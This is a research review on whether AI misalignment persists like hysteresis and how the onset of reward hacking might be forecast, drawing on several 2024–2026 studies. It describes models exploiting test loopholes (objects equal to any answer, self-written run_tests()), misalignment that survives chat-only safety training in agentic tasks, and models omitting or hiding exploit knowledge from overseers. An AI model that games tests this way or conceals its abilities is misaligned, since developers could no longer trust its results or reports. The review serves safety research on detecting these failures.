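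In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) undid and restored a model's safety training over five rounds. Both kinds of training became less effective, and the model's general ability declined modestly. Its behavior after undoing and its behavior after restoring also grew more alike, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that both would eventually stabilize. If the model were switching between two fixed stable states, we would expect the same two results in every round, so this looks more like slow movement of the weights than a closed hysteresis loop.

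### Drift back toward pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a different kind of persistence. They argue that fine-tuned models are *elastic*, meaning that they tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They consider a model that learns from a large dataset, a small dataset and a little new data that disturbs both. They derive that the loss of compression on each dataset is inversely proportional to its size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the disturbance harms performance on the alignment data roughly a thousand times more than on the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs in series, where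 the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

However, the theorem assumes that the model compresses all the data jointly, so in this theory the final state can't depend on the order of the datasets. The theory might explain why alignment is fragile, but it can't explain hysteresis.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the answers of another. Imitating an earlier model gave a lower training loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, though in the closest one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. They take this as evidence that going back is easier than going forward. But training loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier models wrote more predictable text.

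A second experiment comes closer to testing whether a model's behavior depends on its training history. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, such as favorable film reviews or safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (the versions compared had 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in copies of the small model TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data.

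Here the final data are the same and the histories differ, but the effect is the opposite of what hysteresis would produce. A model with hysteresis would tend to stay in its positive state after more positive training. The decline slowed as negative training continued, but this doesn't show that the models had settled, because Ji and colleagues did not train them until the differences either vanished or became constant.

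The spring comparison also suggests that the system returns to a single resting state, as in gradient flow in a simple valley. If the elastic account is right, it should reassure people who fear that misalignment will lock in, but only if pretraining behavior is good. If pretraining behavior is worse, the same tendency to return to it would erode safety training.

### Misalignment that outlasts repair

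The clearest case of persistence is misalignment learned through reward hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned more broadly. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to work on its own. More varied safety training was more effective.

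This is important for safety because a developer who tested only conversations would think the problem solved. But it is incomplete evidence of hysteresis. The safety training covered conversations and the misbehavior survived in agentic tasks, as we would expect if training has less effect on prompts far from its data. A test of hysteresis would add agentic tasks to the safety training and apply it to both the misaligned model and a model that had never learned to hack. If both ended up equally well behaved, the persistence came from gaps in the original safety training.

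Nadaf found another asymmetry between prevention and repair in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had the model process the same answers under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. He extracted a few directions from the differences in activations and called them a *persona subspace*. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing them only after ordinary harmful fine-tuning eliminated 36% of the misalignment. Removing random directions had almost no effect in either case.

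Hysteresis would explain why an intervention can prevent a state but not fully undo it. But the two interventions differ in more than their timing. The first changed what the model learned throughout a training run, while the second left the weights unchanged. The first also eliminated the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have blocked much more than misalignment.

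One more training stage could make the comparison a fair test. Researchers could take the misaligned model, remove the persona directions that Nadaf's first model lacked from the start, and continue training it on the same harmful data until it stops changing. If its misalignment also fell to zero, both models would have reached the same level, and the 64% that remained earlier would have been due to incomplete training. If its misalignment leveled off well above zero in repeated runs, the model's long-run behavior would depend on its history. Researchers could then vary how strongly they suppress the directions to find the strengths at which misalignment appears and disappears.

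## Whether thresholds can be computed in advance

The experiments proposed so far would find a threshold by crossing it, which is a poor method if the state on the other side is dangerous or hard to reverse. Optimists think that once researchers know the mechanism, they can avoid this by measuring its coefficients while the old state is still stable and calculating where that state will lose stability.

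The Millennium Bridge is an example of a threshold that could be predicted from measurements taken below it. Each walker cancels the same amount of damping, so with a threshold of 166 walkers, 70% of the original damping remains when 50 people are walking and 40% when 100 are. An engineer who had measured only those two values could draw a straight line through them and predict that the damping would run out at about 167 walkers, before anyone had felt the deck sway. With the bridge formula, a designer can calculate the threshold before a bridge is even built.

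Both calculations rely on a law for how stability depends on the control parameter, and the law must hold up to the threshold. Deep linear networks have such laws, and the theory of competing circuits predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it. No law for language models has passed comparable tests. Researchers can also forecast a change in several other ways, which require different amounts of knowledge about the mechanism.

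| Kind of forecast | What someone must measure beforehand | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Closed formula | The coefficients of a known mechanism | A threshold, or the time of a change |
| Warning signal | How quickly small disturbances fade | That a threshold is near |
| Learned precursor | Something that preceded the change in earlier runs | That onset is near |
| Fitted simulator | Detailed records of earlier, cheaper runs | The onset time |

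### A formula for attention

A transformer's attention heads set how much each earlier token contributes to the choice of the next one. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derives a formula for when a single head's output switches from good content to bad.

The model represents each token as a vector. The dot product of two vectors is larger when they are longer and when they point in more similar directions. At each step, the attention head takes the dot product of the latest token with every token so far, and weights each token in proportion to the exponential of the result. The weighted sum of the tokens is the context vector. The next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the context vector.

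Suppose the prompt is a single token P, and the head has since produced n copies of a good token G. The latest token is G, so the context vector is proportional to

e^(P·G) P + n e^(G·G) G.

A bad token B comes next if this vector has a larger dot product with B than with G. Suppose the prompt favors good content (P·G > P·B), but good content itself favors bad content (G·B > G·G). Each new G then adds the same push toward B, while the prompt's pull toward G stays fixed. The push wins when n reaches

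n* = e^(P·G − G·G) × P·(G − B) / G·(B − G).

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, illustrate this with P = (0.4, −0.3), G = (0.8, 0) and B = (0.9, 0.5). For these vectors, n* is almost exactly 1, so the output turns bad after one good token. They also show how other content can affect when the output turns bad. If the conversation starts with two copies of P and two of another token C, the output turns bad after one good token when C = (0.2, 0.2), which leans toward B. When C = (−0.2, −0.2), the formula gives four good tokens.

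Tokens accumulate by themselves, so n* is an onset time rather than a threshold. The threshold is at G·B = G·G, where good output becomes self-sustaining. Near this threshold n* becomes large, just as the wait gets long near a threshold in the amplitude equation. If G·(B − G) fell from 0.08 to 0.008 in the one-token example and nothing else changed, n* would rise from 1 to 10. Training determines these dot products, so a developer who could measure them would have a real control parameter.

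The condition G·B > G·G can hold only if B is longer than G, so the switch depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. Transformers rescale their activations to a standard length before each attention layer, which could weaken the effect. Johnson and Huo argue that rescaling shifts n* without removing the mechanism.

The 2025 formula is exact, but only for a simplified head in which identity matrices replace the learned matrices that a real head applies before taking dot products. Johnson and Huo checked the formula against a simulation of the same simplified head, and the two methods both gave n* = 10. This agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't show that a real model behaves this way.

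### Tests of the attention formula on real models

For real models, Johnson and Huo treat the whole network as one effective head. They replace the tokens with activations from the second-to-last layer, averaged over six phrases for each kind of content, such as "The Earth is round" for good and "The Earth is flat" for bad. They tested six models with 124 to 410 million weights on three loaded prompts, including one asking whether the Earth is flat.

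The formula correctly classified the change as immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, excluding two that were too close to call. With those two included, the reported result is 16 of 18 correct, while always guessing "immediate" would have been correct in 13. A method with that 72% accuracy would get at least 16 of 18 right about 9% of the time, so the improvement could be luck. The cases are also not independent, because the same three prompts recur for every model.

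The test is also partly circular. They let the model write one token, then predict an immediate change if its activations have a larger dot product with the bad average than with the good one. They use the same condition to decide whether the observed change was immediate, so in those cases the prediction and the observation agree by definition.

A separate check avoids this problem by having another language model judge 704 generated sentences by their meaning. In 16 of the 18 cases, its judgments matched the vector-based results on whether bad content appeared. Both mismatches involved negation, where a true sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" has nearly the same words as the false claim. However, off-topic and garbled sentences also counted as bad, and models this small produce many of them. The check supports using vectors to detect bad output more than it supports the formula for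 timing.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, and report that the formula predicted the right class in 19 of 21 cases. Only three of those cases come from the larger model. They compare the result with a coin flip, which is an easier baseline to beat than always guessing "immediate". They also found that, for the flat-Earth prompt, the balance between the two kinds of content leaned slightly toward the good answer in Pythia-12B's early layers and strongly toward the bad one by the end. Anyone using the formula would therefore have to measure the vectors in the late layers.

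Their evidence from larger systems is indirect. They analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. Replies were more likely to be harmful when more of the earlier conversation had been harmful, but its length made almost no difference. Johnson and Huo had published the original formula 11 months before this dataset appeared, and they regard the result as a confirmed prediction. But the analysis uses behavior labels rather than the model's vectors, so it can't test any value of n*. Harmful content could also persist for more ordinary reasons, such as a user returning repeatedly to the same delusion.

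### A critical precision for concepts

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, calculates a threshold for a different event, the point at which a network's activations can first be divided into clusters that might represent concepts. Yang attaches a *probe*, a small statistical model that reads the network's activations without affecting them. The probe models the activations as several round clusters with movable centers. The clusters all have the same precision β, which is 1 divided by the variance of a cluster, so a larger β means tighter clusters.

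When the clusters are wide, a single one covers all the activations, and every center does best at their average. To see when this stops being true, we can place two centers at a small distance ε on either side of the average, in a direction where the activations have variance σ². The probe's loss then changes by approximately

(β/2)(1 − βσ²)ε² + cε⁴,

where c is positive. As long as βσ² is below 1, the lowest point is at ε = 0. Above 1, the centers move apart, and their distance grows continuously from zero. This is a pitchfork bifurcation with soft onset. It happens first in the direction where the activations vary most, so the threshold is

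β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the activations).

If the largest variance is 4, the threshold is 0.25. At that value, the clusters are as wide as the spread of the activations. Calculating the threshold requires no labels or knowledge of the task, and the result is exact for this probe when the activations are held fixed.

During training, the activations change and the probe learns its own precision, so β and β_c both change. Yang tracked them in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97. β passed β_c near step 37, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy began to rise. Test accuracy passed 50% near step 8,900 on average.

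Yang interprets the long wait as slow escape from a state that has become unstable. But the proven bifurcation is in the probe's centers, so it doesn't show that the network's weights or activations lost stability at step 37.

The crossing also predicts grokking poorly. It occurred within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs, including three without weight decay that did not grok within 50,000 steps. Those three runs ended with the highest average ratio of β to β_c. The timing of the crossing may partly reflect the probe's starting precision and learning rate, which were the same in every run.

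Weight decay was a better predictor of the time to grokking. As Yang reduced it from 1.0 to 0.1 across six settings, the average time rose from 8,900 to about 147,000 steps. A power law with an exponent of −1.23 fitted four of the settings to within 10% but was off by 16% and 26% at the other two. Yang presents it as an empirical pattern, not a result of the bifurcation theory. It could still be useful for forecasting. A power law fitted to only the three strongest settings would predict about 203,000 steps at the weakest, 38% too many.

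The forecast in Yang's title is about individual features. Yang trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes a model's activations using a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. Yang trained it on Pythia-160M and measured how consistently each feature responded to a single part of speech. The features that scored in the top tenth after 5% of training ended with an average score of 0.82. Yang describes this as more than 12 times the baseline of 0.067, which is one divided by the number of parts of speech. But a typical feature ended at 0.56, so the top early features scored about 50% higher than features picked at random. The early scores are useful for ranking features, though ranking them doesn't require calculating a threshold.

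In image networks, altering the training settings changed the ratio of β to β_c about eight epochs before it changed a measure of performance. One altered run ended up worse than normal and another better, so the ratio could be used to detect a difference but not to tell whether it was harmful. Yang ran each setting only once and chose the cutoffs afterward.

### Variance and autocorrelation as warnings

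Critical slowing down could provide a warning even if nobody knows the mechanism. Let x be a small deviation from a stable state that recovers at rate λ, while random disturbances keep pushing it away. Without the disturbances, x would shrink at rate λ and x² at rate 2λ. If the disturbances add s² to the variance v in each unit of time, then

v′ = −2λv + s²,

and v settles at s²/(2λ). A fraction e^(−λ) of any deviation survives for one unit of time, so this is also the correlation between successive measurements, known as the *lag-one autocorrelation*. If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as a threshold approaches, the variance grows tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.95.

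Tracking both variance and recovery speed helps rule out some false alarms. Cutting the batch size to a quarter, for example, quadruples the variance of the gradient noise but doesn't slow recovery. Counting a rare behavior can also mislead. If the share of attempts that hack the reward rises from 0.1% to 1%, the sampling variance of the measured share increases about tenfold, whether or not any state is losing stability.

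Estimating the threshold from a warning requires extrapolating the recovery rate to zero, and the right curve depends on the kind of bifurcation. Near a pitchfork, the rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the threshold, but near a saddle-node it falls as the square root of that distance. In the three-layer linear network, the recovery rates at weight penalties of β = 0.4 and 0.45 are 0.77 and 0.37. A straight line through these rates reaches zero at 0.495, while a line through their squares, which suits a saddle-node, reaches zero at 0.465. The true threshold is 0.472, so an engineer who relied on the first estimate might consider 0.48 safe and permanently lose the feature.

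The measurements also become less reliable near the threshold, where they are more important. When the autocorrelation is 0.95, successive readings are nearly identical, and a thousand of them determine the variance about as well as 50 independent ones, with an uncertainty of about 20%. The control parameter must also stay nearly constant while the experimenter collects the data.

Some abrupt changes happen without such warning. In the hard-onset example, a large disturbance can make the system jump before μ reaches the threshold. If μ stays fixed until the jump, the variance and autocorrelation need not rise beforehand, because the stability of the old state does not change.

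Logistic growth from the first step gives no warning either, because the old state has no recovery rate to measure. An experimenter could also get a false alarm by tracking one of a network's flat directions, where the autocorrelation is near 1 from the start.

### A precursor to reward hacking

Researchers can also look for something that reliably precedes a particular failure. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did this for reward hacking in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.

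The researchers questioned saved copies of the model about a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed a complete set of tests. For each solution, they asked whether it was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and what weakness in those tests it exploited. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The precursor score was the share of solutions for which the model's answers to all three questions scored at least 4.

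The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began near step 164. Hacking counted as sustained when it occurred in at least 25% of attempts in two consecutive evaluations. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 cutoff descriptive, so the 40-step lead describes these runs and doesn't measure how well an alarm with a preset cutoff would work. They report that the order of events was the same for nearby cutoffs.

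A comparison among 200 copies of the model saved before onset is more convincing. Among copies that hacked on fewer than 5% of attempts, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the precursor score was low and 37% if it was high. The score therefore provided information that the current rate did not. The recent trend in hacking may provide some of the same information. If hacking grew logistically from 2% to 37% in 20 steps, the rate would have been about 0.4% ten steps before reaching 2%, and a large enough sample would have revealed the growth. Comparing the score with a forecast from this trend would show how much the score adds.

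The score seems to measure whether the model has learned how to hack, not whether it is about to. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73, so a warning based on it would have continued while hacking declined. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. A high score is therefore a sign of danger if the reward has loopholes, and a forecast also needs information about the reward.

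Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a sign available even earlier. In their experiments, a language model graded the answers, and they added a bonus for one known irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They compared how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Hacking tended to start earlier when the feature was relatively more common in good answers. In the six settings where hacking occurred, it began between steps 68 and 478. Ranking these settings by how much more common the feature was in good answers, and again by how early hacking began, gave a correlation of 0.83. This makes sense because training that rewards good answers also spreads the features that go with them. But the result rests on only six cases,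 and hacking never appeared in two other settings.

### A simulator fitted to smaller runs

The most detailed forecasts of onset come from a simulator. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs with more than 19 million attempts at programming problems. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version and earn full reward without solving the problem. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

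In these experiments, the initial rate of hacking did not determine the onset time. One model that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway mark. Even with the same starting model, the onset time changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs. This is not surprising if hacking grows logistically, because the onset time then depends on the growth rate as well as the starting frequency.

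SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other result on each of the 992 problems, without using the model's weights. At each simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities and, as GRPO does, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its problem. It then updates the log-odds on every problem by an amount that depends on which attempts occurred and on learned influences between problems, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The result resembles the logistic equation, but with hundreds of linked behaviors and random sampling.

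Deng and colleagues fitted these influences to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. They then forecast how training would go for the larger Qwen3-4B under eight recipes, and did ten real runs of each for comparison. The simulator received attempts from the untrained 4B model but no data from its training. They simulated each recipe 100 times to get a distribution of onset times.

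The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. For comparison, five real runs of each recipe were also used to predict the other five.

| Recipe for the 4B model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
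| Problems most prone to hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems most prone to hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The zeros in the first row probably mean that no run reached the halfway mark, so the last training step was recorded as the onset for both the real and simulated runs. Excluding this recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

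The simulator outperforms real training because the real runs vary a lot, and the 23.5% includes the randomness of both halves. Someone who knew the typical onset across all ten runs would still be off by roughly half as much, or about 12%, when predicting five of them. SimHack's error is therefore close to the smallest that this test could detect.

The forecasts take little computing once the simulator exists. The ten smaller runs took about 133 hours on a single graphics processor, and one run of the 4B model took about 49. But to estimate how often the untrained model hacks, Deng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 attempts at each problem, about a million in total, which is roughly 20 times as many as an average training run of the 4B model generated. They need to do this sampling only once for each starting model, but rare behaviors will always require large samples.

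They also used SimHack to choose among ways of ordering the problems. In real training, the four chosen orders delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler ones. The candidates were designed to delay hacking, so some of the benefit may come from the designs rather than the simulator's selection. Testing a few designs the simulator ranked low would separate the two effects.

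SimHack predicts onset times without a control parameter, stability calculation, dominant mode or anything else from bifurcation theory. Its success doesn't show that a threshold exists, but it might still help to find one. Researchers could use it to simulate many recipes with smaller and smaller rewards for hacking and see whether the hacking eventually dies out. They would have to confirm the answer with real runs, particularly because the simulator learned from runs in which hacking took over.

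### What would carry a forecast to the frontier

The constant k in the bridge formula is useful on new bridges because it describes walkers, who are much the same everywhere. Forecasts for the largest AI models need coefficients that likewise stay the same as models grow, or change predictably. SimHack's influences between problems are a promising candidate, since they carried over to a model about seven times larger. But one comparison can't show whether the error grows with the difference in size. Researchers could fit the simulator to the 0.6B model and forecast several larger ones, up to the largest they can train repeatedly. If the error rose steadily with size, they would know how large a model they could trust the simulator to forecast.

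Users of the attention formula measure the vectors anew for each model, so it doesn't rely on coefficients from other models. At the frontier, the problem is access, since outsiders can't see the activations of most commercial models. The developers can, and they could record values of n* before running the conversations. Yang's threshold has a more basic problem, because a probe attached directly to the activations of even a small language model starts out above its threshold, so there is no crossing to observe.

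The precursor score depends on the model's answers about how a test could be exploited, and a more capable model might understate what it knows. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the model's written reasoning while solving problems already omitted about a third of the exploit knowledge that direct questions revealed. The researchers could detect the three kinds of knowledge in the model's activations, slightly earlier than in its answers, which offers some protection against misleading replies. Developers would have to avoid training the model to lower the score, since it might learn to hide signs of the ability instead of losing it.

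All of these methods also need better tests for false alarms. Researchers usually study reward hacking in environments where they have planted a loophole, so most runs end in hacking and an alarm is nearly always right. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of the runs that will end in hacking and goes off in 10% of the others. If half the runs would end in hacking, 10% of the alarms are false. If only one in 50 would, about 84% are false, and a developer who had to stop training each time would soon ignore them.

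Thresholds are hardest to predict for new failures. SimHack requires the same set of problems in both models, a detector for the hack, and smaller runs in which the hack occurs. If a large model discovers a loophole that no small model can find, the smaller runs contain no examples of the hack to fit. Researchers could test how serious this is by including a loophole that only their larger models can exploit, and asking forecasters who have seen only the smaller runs to commit to a prediction before the larger runs begin.
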